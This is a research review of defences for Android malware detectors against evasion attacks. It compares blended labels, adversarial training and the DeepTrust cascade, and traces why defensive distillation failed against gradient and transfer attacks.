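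Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also compared the networks' embeddings, the 64 numbers that the last hidden layer computes for each app. They plotted these in two dimensions using two standard methods, UMAP and t-SNE. The plots for networks trained on blended labels looked much like those for the ordinary network. However, all these comparisons used unaltered apps, and two networks that agree closely on those can still give different scores to apps that an attacker has modified.

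### Adversarial training did more

Adversarial training made a much larger difference to the same small network. The version that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used trains on each batch of apps several times, and each repeat updates the weights and revises the altered features for the next one. The table compares the two networks above with two that were trained this way without blended labels, one with up to 75 altered features and the other with up to 100.

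| Training | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Correlation with ordinary logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% | 1 |
| Blended labels, λ = 0.2 | 77.4% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 0.97 |
| Adversarial, up to 75 features | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% | 0.82 |
| Adversarial, up to 100 features | 84.2% | 37.7% | 17.6% | 9.6% | 0.87 |

At 25 changes, adversarial training raised the detection rate by 16 to 22 percentage points, while blended labels raised it by 5. At 100 changes, adversarial training nearly doubled the detection rate. Some of this advantage may come from flagging apps more readily, because both adversarially trained networks wrongly flagged slightly more than 1% of the benign apps. That error rate would have disqualified them from the competition.

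Herzog and colleagues instead changed how the network combines its features. In their detector, MalSets, adding a feature can never lower an app's malware score. None of their five attacks, which only add code to malicious apps, got any detected malware past it. The constraint makes the detector less accurate, because harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour. Its F1 score on unattacked apps was 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for a similar design without the constraint. The guarantee also wouldn't fully cover the ELSA attack, which can remove some features as well as add them.

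### The winning system

DeepTrust combines two networks with the same architecture, which has three hidden layers and is different from the small network above. The first had strong adversarial training together with blended labels at λ = 0.5. The second had weaker adversarial training and hard labels, and produces fewer false alarms. They work in a cascade:

1. If the first network's score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags the app.
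2. If not, and the second network's score is at least 0.5, DeepTrust flags the app.
3. If neither score is high enough, an anomaly detector trained on benign apps determines which network decides. Either the second network's benign verdict stands, or DeepTrust goes back to the first network and flags the app if its score is at least 0.5.

An attacker therefore has to find one set of changes that brings the second network's score below 0.5 and the first network's score below 0.78, or in some cases below 0.5. A detector that averaged the two scores would be easier to evade, because a very low score from one network could offset a high score from the other.

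The cascade also makes the score a poor guide for the attacker's search. Suppose the first network gives an app 0.80 and the second gives 0.95. DeepTrust returns 0.80. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the first score to 0.76, the decision passes to the second network and the returned score rises to 0.95. A search that keeps the lowest-scoring candidates will tend to discard this change, even though it was progress. An attacker who could see both networks' scores would not have this problem.

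The next table compares DeepTrust with each of its two networks alone and with the runner-up, Sec-SVM, a linear classifier that the organisers supplied as a baseline. Sec-SVM's training spreads the weight evenly over many features, so changing a few of them has less effect.

| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
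| First network (λ = 0.5) | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Second network (hard labels) | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |

After 100 changes, DeepTrust caught 249 malicious apps and Sec-SVM caught 68. That lead is far too large to be due to chance in the test sample. The small network with blended labels caught 72, so on its own it would have beaten Sec-SVM by only four apps.

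Much of DeepTrust's advantage at 100 changes comes from the cascade. When attacked separately, the first network caught 155 apps and the second caught 54, for a total of at most 209 different apps. The cascade caught 249. Either 100 changes are often too few to fool both networks at once, or the jumps in the score made the search less effective. The published results don't show which explanation is right. This matters because a better search would overcome only the second obstacle.

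Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested simpler cascades that left out the anomaly detector and used the ordinary hard-label network as the second network. By their stated rules, such a cascade flags an app whenever either network scores it at 0.5 or more. At 25 changes, the cascade with the λ = 0.2 network detected 23.4%, compared with 20.6% for that network alone. Averaging the two networks' scores instead gave 15.8%. With the network adversarially trained on up to 75 changes, the cascade raised detection from 31.4% to 40.1%.

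They take this as evidence that a cascade works best when its networks represent apps differently, since the adversarially trained network had the lowest correlation with the ordinary one. If that is right, blended labels are a weak way to create such differences. But the evidence is limited, and one published result doesn't fit the stated rules. A cascade that flags everything either network flags must detect at least as much malware as each network does alone. Yet the cascade with the other adversarially trained network detected 82.2% of the unaltered malware, while that network alone detected 84.2%.

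Nobody has published a version of DeepTrust without the blended labels, so the labels' contribution to its success is unknown. The team looked for values of λ that improved robustness when combined with adversarial training, which suggests they saw some benefit during tuning, but they don't report how large it was.

When the small network had the strongest adversarial training, with ten repeats of each batch and up to 100 altered features chosen by gradient, it detected less than half of the unaltered malware. DeepTrust's first network used the same settings and detected 80.2%. Blended labels may have made such aggressive training workable. However, the first network also had an extra hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.70 (training randomly switched off 70% of the hidden units at each step), and these could explain the difference equally well.

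### Attacks on real apps

On the track that modifies real app files, the attack reduced DeepTrust's detection rate only slightly, from 78.3% of the malware (979 apps) to 77.7% (971 apps). Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran this test themselves, and DeepTrust was not an official entry on the track.

The attack first tests possible changes, such as adding a permission or disguising a component's name, on copies of the malicious app. It keeps the changes that a software tool can apply without errors. A genetic search then looks for a combination of them that lowers the detector's score. The search is slow because it builds and scores a new app file for every candidate. The attack also gives the attacker fewer options than editing a list of features directly.

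The best official entry, a neural network called C-PCT, fell from 59.2% to 35.8%, and Sec-SVM, a linear detector, fell from 75.4% to 11.7% under the same attack that barely affected DeepTrust. C-PCT lost less than Sec-SVM, even though it had no adversarial training or blended labels, so part of DeepTrust's result might come simply from using a neural network. The 77.7% can't be credited to the blended labels, because there are no figures on this track for DeepTrust's separate networks or for a network with hard labels.

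It also may not hold up against a better attack. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) modified 100 malicious apps from the ELSA data to evade three other detectors, including Sec-SVM. When limited to 40 queries to the detector, an earlier method succeeded with 30% to 33% of the apps, while their new attack succeeded with 85% to 96%. The new attack first tests which kinds of change affect the detector most, then concentrates on those. It could make up to 300 changes per app, three times the limit in the ELSA track. Of the 50 altered apps they ran on a phone, 46 behaved as before.

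Scano and colleagues did not test DeepTrust. No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment with blended labels, or an attack designed against DeepTrust.

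## How does the mixing weight affect false positives and detection under attack?

As the mixing weight λ increased, the small network flagged more apps, both malicious and benign. Its detection rate under moderate attacks first rose and then fell. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give exact figures for three values of λ.

| λ | Benign apps flagged (of 5,000) | Detected, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
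|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 (0.38%) | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 23 (0.46%) | 77.4% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.4 | 39 (0.78%) | 79.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% | 6.6% |

Detection after 25 changes fell by 52 apps between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, about 2.7 times the standard error. False positives rose by 20 between λ = 0 and λ = 0.4, 2.6 times the standard error. The choice of test apps probably doesn't explain either change, but each row comes from a single training run. The rise from 19 to 23 false positives could easily be chance, and so could the λ = 0.4 network's lead after 100 changes, when it caught 82 malicious apps and the hard-label network caught 65.

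Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also plotted other values of λ and report that small ones, such as 0.1 and 0.2, made the network more robust, while high ones made it less so. They say this is because, at high λ, the labels depend more on the forest's predictions than on the true labels, which are more informative.

Research on image classifiers makes this plausible. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares ordinary distillation with a control that replaces the secondary model's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. The control was at least as accurate, but only distillation made the student repeat more of the secondary model's mistakes. The forest detects only 5.3% of malware after 25 changes, so a student that copies its mistakes could also miss modified malware.

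But copying the forest doesn't explain the other columns. The forest that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested on its own flagged 20 benign apps and caught only 54.4% of the unaltered malware. If the network imitated it more closely as λ rose, it should have caught less unaltered malware, but it caught more. Something else must have made the network more likely to flag apps.

### Comparing networks at the same false positive rate

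Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues set aside the competition's 1% limit for this experiment and flagged any app that scored at least 0.5. With a fixed cut-off, a network that gives higher scores to everything looks more robust. Lowering the cut-off has the same effect. If a malicious app has a logit of 4 and loses 0.3 with each added feature, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the number of changes the attacker needs from 14 to 17 without changing the network.

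Counting only the malware that each network detected before the attack removes the advantage of having detected more to begin with. After 25 changes, the hard-label network still detected 20% of this malware, the λ = 0.2 network 27% and the λ = 0.4 network 21%. The correction is only partial, because a low cut-off still makes these apps harder to push below it.

The λ = 0.4 network would need a higher cut-off to reduce its false positives from 39 to 19, which could only lower its detection rate under attack. After 25 changes it caught just 14 more malicious apps than the hard-label network, so it might well catch fewer at the higher cut-off. The λ = 0.2 network is more likely to keep its advantage, since it caught 66 more malicious apps with only four more false positives. How many of the 66 it would still catch at an equal false positive rate depends on how many altered apps scored just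 above 0.5, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't report.

Their results include one comparison at equal false positive rates, apparently by accident. They also tested two detectors that average the scores of the hard-label network and a network trained on blended labels. Both flagged 19 benign apps, the same number as the hard-label network alone.

| Detector, each with 19 false positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
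|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Average of hard labels and λ = 0.2 | 77.1% | 15.8% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Average of hard labels and λ = 0.4 | 78.1% | 14.7% | 9.5% | 5.0% |

Blended labels still help on unaltered malware but no longer help under attack. This calls for caution, but it doesn't show that blended labels are useless against attackers, because averaging itself makes a detector easier to evade.

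A proper comparison would set each network's cut-off separately. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) did this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, which compared nine versions of a Windows malware detector. They chose cut-offs that gave each version a false positive rate of 0.5%, 1% or 2% on the same benign files. They then attacked only the malware that all nine versions had detected, so every attack success rate had the same denominator.

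Testing only on files that all nine versions detected makes the test set smaller and easier, since even the weakest version recognised every file in it. For one month, the set contained 453 files at the 2% setting and 97 at 0.5%. Li and colleagues therefore also reported detection rates on all the unaltered malware. One of their defences cut the attack's success rate to about 3%, but its detection rate on unaltered malware was 32% to 44% lower than that of the undefended detector. Another defence let about 5% of attacks through, and its detection rate on unaltered malware was at most 4% lower.

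The cut-off also has to come from data other than the test set. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, found that earlier malware studies had either picked their cut-offs on the test set or not explained how they picked them. Nobody can set a deployed detector's cut-off on its test set, because the files it will scan aren't available yet. When the researchers set the cut-offs on validation data instead, they found that some detection rates had been wrong by 35% or more in relative terms.

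### How class weights can add false positives

The extra false positives at high λ may come from how blended labels combine with class weights. If a weight w multiplies the malicious term of the loss, training pushes an app's score above 0.5 once its blended label exceeds 1/(1 + w), which is about 0.105 at the winning system's weight of 8.5.

A benign app's blended label is λ times the forest's probability. At λ = 0.2, training pushes a benign app towards a malicious verdict if the forest scores it above 0.53, a score at which the forest itself would flag it. At λ = 0.4, a forest score above 0.26 is enough. The table gives the target scores for four benign apps.

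| Forest's probability | Target, λ = 0.2 | Target, λ = 0.4 | Target, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

At λ = 0.1, a benign app's target is at most 0.1, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Uniform smoothing would be much worse at high λ because it gives every benign app a target of λ/2. Above λ = 0.21, every benign app in the training set would have a target on the malicious side.

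The calculation fits the small rise in false positives at λ = 0.2 and the doubling at λ = 0.4. It also fits the rise in detection of unaltered malware, because a network that labels more apps malicious catches more malware. However, the calculation depends on how the programmer codes the loss. *BCEWithLogitsLoss*, a standard loss function in the machine learning library PyTorch, has two weight settings. The pos_weight setting multiplies the malicious term, as above, while the weight setting multiplies an example's whole loss. Setting weight to 8.5 for each malicious app makes those apps count for more but leaves every target equal to its blended label, so no benign app's target would cross 0.5 at these values of λ.

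The two settings give the same result with hard labels but can differ with soft ones. K. Frank, in the forum thread *"pos_weight" and "weight" parameters in BCEWithLogitsLoss*, points out that with soft labels no example is purely positive or negative, and pos_weight acts on the positive part of every example's loss. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues list 8.5 as a "Pos. Class Weight", which suggests the pos_weight setting, but they don't print the formula or give the weight for the small networks. Anyone reusing their method should check the loss in their public code before choosing λ.

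If this is the cause, a different cut-off would remove most of the effect. Multiplying the malicious term by 8.5 should ideally make the network learn odds of an app being malicious that are 8.5 times higher. Flagging apps at 0.5 is then equivalent to flagging them at 0.105 without the weight, and raising the cut-off to 0.895 would cancel the weight's effect.

### How the winning system could use λ = 0.5

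The first network in DeepTrust used λ = 0.5 and wrongly flagged 85 of the 5,000 benign apps (1.70%), so on its own it would have exceeded the competition's 1% limit. The blended labels may not be the cause, since adversarial training also raises false positives. The two small networks trained adversarially with hard labels flagged 53 and 78 benign apps.

The first network alone flagged 85 benign apps, and the second alone flagged 22. In the cascade, the second network can overrule the first when the first gives a score below 0.78. The cascade flagged 49 benign apps, or 0.98%, so it cleared at least 36 of the first network's false positives. The number of unaltered malicious apps it caught also fell, from 1,002 to 979.

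The first network could also have qualified without the cascade if its cut-off had been 0.78. DeepTrust flags every app that this network scores at 0.78 or more, and it flagged only 49 benign apps in total, so the first network alone would have had at most 49 false positives at that cut-off. Part of the cascade's apparent benefit for false positives may therefore come from a stricter cut-off. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't report how much attacked malware the first network would have caught at 0.78.

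The detector stayed under the limit by one app. A detector whose true false positive rate was 1.1% would flag 49 or fewer of 5,000 benign apps nearly a quarter of the time. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs by hand to meet the limit, and don't say which benign apps they used for this.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a score that penalises such overshoots. It is the detection rate minus the excess over the target false positive rate, with the excess expressed as a fraction of the target. With a 1% target, DeepTrust scores 0.78 on unaltered malware, and its first network alone scores 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. A lower target increases the penalty for the same false positive rate. For example, a detector with a 90% detection rate and 0.11% false positives scores 0.80 with a 0.1% target, but −9.1 with a 0.01% target.

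### What the differences mean when malware is rare

The benchmark's test set has four benign apps for each malicious one, so even at λ = 0.4 about 96% of the alarms on unaltered apps were correct. Malware is much rarer in practice. Nguyen and colleagues cite a ratio of about 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 malicious and 80,000 benign apps, with no attack.

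| Detector | Malware caught | False positives | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 754 | 304 | 71% |
| λ = 0.2 | 774 | 368 | 68% |
| λ = 0.4 | 793 | 624 | 56% |
| DeepTrust's first network (λ = 0.5) | 802 | 1,360 | 37% |
| DeepTrust | 783 | 784 | 50% |

The model trained with λ = 0.4 detects 39 more malicious apps than the one trained on hard labels and produces 320 more false positives, or about eight for each extra detection. With λ = 0.2, there are about three additional false positives for each extra detection.

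Whether that is acceptable depends on how many files the detector scans. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a detector for malicious Python packages on 91,949 uploads to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, over 37 days. They tuned it to a false positive rate of 0.1%. It found 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, which a person can check in minutes. The hard-label network's rate of 0.38% would have produced about 9 false alarms a day, and the 0.78% measured at λ = 0.4 would have produced about 19. PyPI tried malware scanning in 2020 and gave it up two years later because of false positives.

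Montaruli and colleagues tuned the same detector to a 10% false positive rate for a company that used only 1,596 packages, and it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. Production malware detectors usually need a rate of 0.1% or less, according to Nguyen and colleagues. None of the small networks met that limit at a cut-off of 0.5, and the benchmark can hardly test it because 0.1% of its benign apps is only five apps.

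### Does smoothing spoil the ranking of apps?

A cut-off can only work well if the network ranks malicious apps above benign ones. When the limit on false positives is strict, a few benign apps with very high scores can force the cut-off so high that most malware gets through.

Uniform smoothing tends to damage this part of the ranking. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure. They trained image networks that differed only in λ, tested them on a mixture of photographs and sketches, and counted the errors among each network's 9,088 most confident predictions. There were 168 errors with hard labels, 470 at λ = 0.1 and 905 at λ = 0.3. On photographs alone, smoothing slightly improved overall accuracy, but no smoothed network could classify more than a tiny share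 of the images while keeping its error rate at 1%.

They explain this with the gradient of the loss. Compared with hard labels, uniform smoothing pushes the largest logit down with a strength of

λ(1 − P_error − 1/K),

where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong and K is the number of classes. Correct predictions therefore lose more confidence than wrong ones, which leaves the wrong ones higher in the ranking.

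In a detector with one logit, uniform smoothing at λ = 0.2 pushes malicious apps down and benign apps up with equal strength, 0.10. With blended labels, the push depends on the forest's score. It is 0.01 for a malicious app scored 0.95, but 0.16 for a benign app scored 0.8. Blending with a good forest should therefore disturb the ranking less than uniform smoothing for most apps, but more for benign apps with high forest scores, which are probably the most likely false positives. This is only a prediction, because Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't report how well their networks rank apps.

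The damage may also be smaller for a network like the one used on the Android data. Xia and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on two small two-class business datasets. Even at λ = 0.6, smoothing hurt the ranking less than it had on images. They suggest this is because the data were simpler and easier to fit, but warn that there were too few errors to measure the effect precisely. The Android data, with almost 1.5 million sparse features, may be harder to fit.

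Recalibrating a two-class detector by dividing every logit by a temperature won't repair a bad ranking, because the apps stay in the same order. Xia and colleagues fixed much of the damage in their image networks by dividing the logits by their overall size. This doesn't work with two classes. Once the two logits are centred on zero, they are always equal and opposite, so dividing them by their size gives every app the same confidence.

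*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends methods that can reorder the examples, such as ensembles. Nguyen and colleagues found that combining five training runs of the same kind of model raised malware detection from 69% to 80% at a false positive rate of 0.001%. The averaged networks in the Android experiment also caught more unaltered malware at 19 false positives, but they did not improve detection under attack.

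Smoothing has one practical advantage at strict cut-offs. Overconfident networks give many inputs scores so close to 1 that a computer may store them all as exactly 1, and no cut-off can then separate them. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), low-precision storage rounded 20% of the scores from an ordinarily trained network to exactly 1, compared with 40% from a distilled network and none from a network with uniform smoothing. Storing logits instead of probabilities avoids most of the problem for any network.

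### Choosing λ for a detector

The choice of mixing weight should start from the false positive rate that reviewers can handle. If a service scans 20,000 benign apps a day and its staff can review ten false alarms, the limit is 0.05%. Setting a cut-off that meets this rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 false positives, which requires about 200,000 benign apps not used in training, or 10,000 if the limit is 1%.

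It is sensible to try λ values from 0.05 to 0.2, alongside hard labels and uniform smoothing at the same λ. If the loss uses a pos_weight of w, λ should stay below 1/(1 + w), or the weight should apply to whole examples instead. DeepTrust's λ = 0.5 is a poor default because Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose it for a network that also had strong adversarial training, and they relied on a cascade to control false positives.

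Each candidate needs several training runs and its own cut-off, set on the separate benign apps. The attack should run against that cut-off, because an attack that stops once a score falls below 0.5 is a poor test of a detector that flags apps at 0.9. If no value of λ beats hard labels by more than the variation between runs, hard labels are the better choice because they don't need a second model.

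λ could also vary between apps. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that image networks were most overconfident about the images that were easiest to attack. The researchers sorted the training images into ten groups by the size of the change needed to fool an ordinary network, and gave each group its own amount of uniform smoothing. After each pass through the data, they softened a group's labels further if the network's confidence on similar validation images exceeded its accuracy. This improved calibration, which was their aim. The method would need a separate test under attack in a malware detector, because it would lower the scores of the malware that is already easiest to disguise.

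## Why did defensive distillation, an earlier defence trained on another model's predictions, fail?

Defensive distillation shrank the gradients that attackers followed to almost zero, but inputs close to the originals could still fool the network. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* in November 2015. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had fooled networks defended this way on every image they tried (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016). Blended labels also come partly from another model's predictions, so they might share the weakness.

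### Training at one temperature, predicting at another

Hinton and colleagues had used distillation to make networks smaller. Papernot and colleagues kept the size the same and used it to make networks harder to attack. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on hard labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100, before the softmax.
2. Run this network on its own training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
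3. Train a new network of the same design on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the new, distilled network with the temperature set back to 1.

They expected the soft labels to discourage overconfidence, because a badly written 7 that looks like a 1 would get a label reflecting both digits. They also argued that a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. For a network with a single logit z, the score p changes with feature x_j at the rate

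∂p/∂x_j = (1/T) · p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x_j,

so if the logits stay the same, a higher T gives a smaller slope. They expected the distilled network to stay insensitive at temperature 1, since changing the temperature doesn't change the weights.

The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The attack, JSMA, used gradients to choose which pixel values to change and could change up to 112 of them. It tried to make each network assign each of 100 images to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

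| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature.

### Why the gradients vanished

Training at a high temperature makes the logits larger, but the argument about sensitivity depends on them staying the same. A score of 0.93 requires a logit of about 259 at T = 100, compared with 2.6 at T = 1. When the temperature is set back to 1, a logit of 259 gives a score that differs from 1 by about 10^(−112). The factor p(1 − p) is equally small, and it shrinks the gradient. The 32-bit numbers that Papernot and colleagues used can't represent positive values much below 10^(−45), so the computer stores such a gradient as zero, which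 leaves an attack that follows the gradient with no direction to move in.

Papernot et al. found that at T = 100, the average gradient was below 10^(−40) for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. Carlini and Wagner measured the logits instead and found that their average size on MNIST had risen from 5.8 to 482.

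Multiplying every logit by the same factor does not move the decision boundary, so the larger logits alone did not make the network harder to fool.

### How attackers got around it

In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. That month, Carlini and Wagner broke it in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They divided the distilled network's logits by T when computing gradients, which restored the gradients without changing any classification, and simplified how JSMA chose pixels. At T = 100, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the difference doesn't show that distillation made the network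 weaker.

Their later attacks searched for the smallest change to an image that would bring the following quantity down to zero:

f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of the target class, 0).

The softmax doesn't appear in this formula, so saturation can't affect it. The attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation, so the table compares how much they had to change the images on average. These results are for randomly chosen target classes at T = 100, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

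| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no security. That understates the gain on CIFAR-10, where two of the three measures nearly doubled, but a pixel change of 0.023 is still only about 6 of 256 brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack's success fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the distance the new attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

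Using logits was not enough by itself, since the original JSMA had used them too and still failed against distilled networks. It gave equal weight to changes in every class's logit, so it could reject a useful pixel because of its effect on a class the network had no chance of predicting. Larger logits made this flaw worse. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why dividing the logits by T did not help the fast gradient sign method. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted version of that method does get past the defence.

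Transfer attacks avoid the problem because they don't need the defended network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner built altered images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, then gave them to a distilled network. When they set the required confidence high enough, nearly all the images fooled the distilled network too. That confidence had to be about twice as high as for transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot co-wrote, also evaded the defence with a substitute model. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded that transfer attacks can evade any defence that hinders the attacker's search but doesn't correct the model's wrong predictions.

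*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, still includes defensive distillation among the available defences, but warns that attacks that don't rely on gradients may defeat it.

### Tests on malware detectors

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), a month before it was first broken. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker knew the networks' weights and could add up to 20 entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. At each step, the attack added the entry that most quickly raised the predicted probability that the app was benign.

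Without a defence, 63% to 69% of the malware these networks had detected evaded them once altered, depending on the share of malware in the training batches. Distillation lowered this to around 40%, and to 38.5% at best. The distilled networks also missed many more unaltered malicious apps, and one network's false positive rate rose from 4% to 6.4%. Distillation helped much less than it had on images, and Grosse and colleagues did not establish why.

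Even this benefit may be partly an artefact. The success rate counts only malware that the network detected before the attack. A network that misses borderline malicious apps, which are probably the easiest to disguise, will have a lower rate without being more robust. The attack also stops if no available feature has a gradient above zero, which can happen merely because saturated gradients round to zero.

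In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017), Stokes, Wang and colleagues tested the defence on Windows programs. They ran 2,373,671 files in an emulator and recorded the text each file unpacked and the system calls it made, producing 50,000 yes-or-no features. Their attacker knew the whole model and changed one feature at a time, removing signs of malware, adding signs of harmless software, or alternating between the two. They assumed that a malware author could rewrite the program to match these changes.

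After 20 changes, distillation at T = 10 had clearly reduced the number of successful attacks, more so than at T = 2, and had little effect on ordinary detection. A majority vote among three or five networks worked even better. Penalising large weights, which also makes a network smoother, gave no useful protection.

Both teams' attacks followed the gradient of the output probability, although Carlini and Wagner had shown the problem with this more than a year before Stokes and colleagues published. In a two-class detector, the problem appears only in extreme cases, because the factor p(1 − p) scales every feature's gradient equally. The ranking of features therefore stays the same until the factor rounds to zero, at a logit of roughly 100. At T = 10, a logit that large corresponds to a score above 0.9999 at the training temperature. Rounding could therefore have protected the most confidently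 detected malware at T = 10, but hardly any at T = 2. Repeating the attacks with the logit's gradient would show how much of the protection was real, but neither team reports doing so.

An attack that uses only scores can have the same problem. A 32-bit score rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17. After distillation at T = 100, any app that scored above about 0.54 at the training temperature would get a score of exactly 1. The genetic algorithm in the Android benchmark would then get the same score for almost every candidate, so it would have no basis for choosing among them.

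### The inventors' revised version

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and gave gradient masking as one reason. Their revised version is closer to blended labels. It keeps part of the hard label and uses a temperature of 1 throughout.

The first network processes each training image 20 times, with different units randomly switched off, and the variation in its logits serves as a measure of uncertainty, u(x). The correct class then gets the probability

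1 − λ · u(x) / u_max,

where u_max is the highest uncertainty in the data. The rest goes to an extra class for outliers. At λ = 0.9, the value they used, an image with half the maximum uncertainty has the label 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class.

On MNIST, three attacks fooled an undefended network on 90.8% to 96.0% of images. The defended network classified many of the less altered images correctly or flagged them as outliers, but one attack still worked at some settings. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.41% to 97.28%. Transfer attacks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that masked gradients were not the main source of protection. The training also included a penalty on the logits, so the labels may not account for all of the protection. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. A malware detector with two classes would need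 an added outlier class to use the method.

### What carries over to blended labels

Blended labels should not cause the saturation that defeated defensive distillation. The network is trained and used at the same temperature, and blended labels shrink its logits, whereas distillation at T = 100 made them about 80 times larger. If rounding affected the Android comparison, it would have made the hard-label network look more robust, because that network should have the larger logits. This reasoning rules out only one form of gradient masking, since an attack can also fail for other reasons.

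The results at temperature 1 are more relevant, because blending is a form of distillation at that temperature. When Papernot and colleagues trained a network entirely on soft labels at T = 1, the attack's success rate fell by about 5 points on MNIST and rose by about 5 points on CIFAR-10. The soft labels gave consistent protection only at higher temperatures. However, the secondary model produced these labels for its own training images, so many of them may have been almost hard.

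A further problem does carry over to label smoothing with a second model's predictions. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that ideal training would make the distilled network reproduce the first network's probabilities exactly. But an exact copy of an undefended network is fooled by the same inputs. Any real gain in robustness has to come from differences between the two networks, and the method does nothing to make those differences helpful.

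Blended labels depend less on the secondary model, because part of each label is still the true answer. But the forest in the Android experiment also trained on unaltered apps, and the labels specify scores only for such apps. The network's score for an app with 25 added features depends on how the network generalises from unaltered apps. The one direct test at 25 changes suggests it may generalise better than it would with hard labels, but soft labels from a model trained only on clean data can't guarantee this.

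### Keeping the soft labels without the masking

In *LTD* (Low Temperature Distillation), Chen and Lee (2021) tried to fix defensive distillation by changing the temperature only for the secondary model. That model, an ordinary network trained on clean images, produces mildly softened labels. The new network keeps the same temperature in training and in use, so its logits don't suddenly become too large for the softmax.

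They also added adversarial training with TRADES, a method that penalises a network for giving different predictions on an image and its attacked version. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Labels | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Soft, T = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| Soft, T = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| Soft, T = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
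| Soft, T = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| Soft, T = 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

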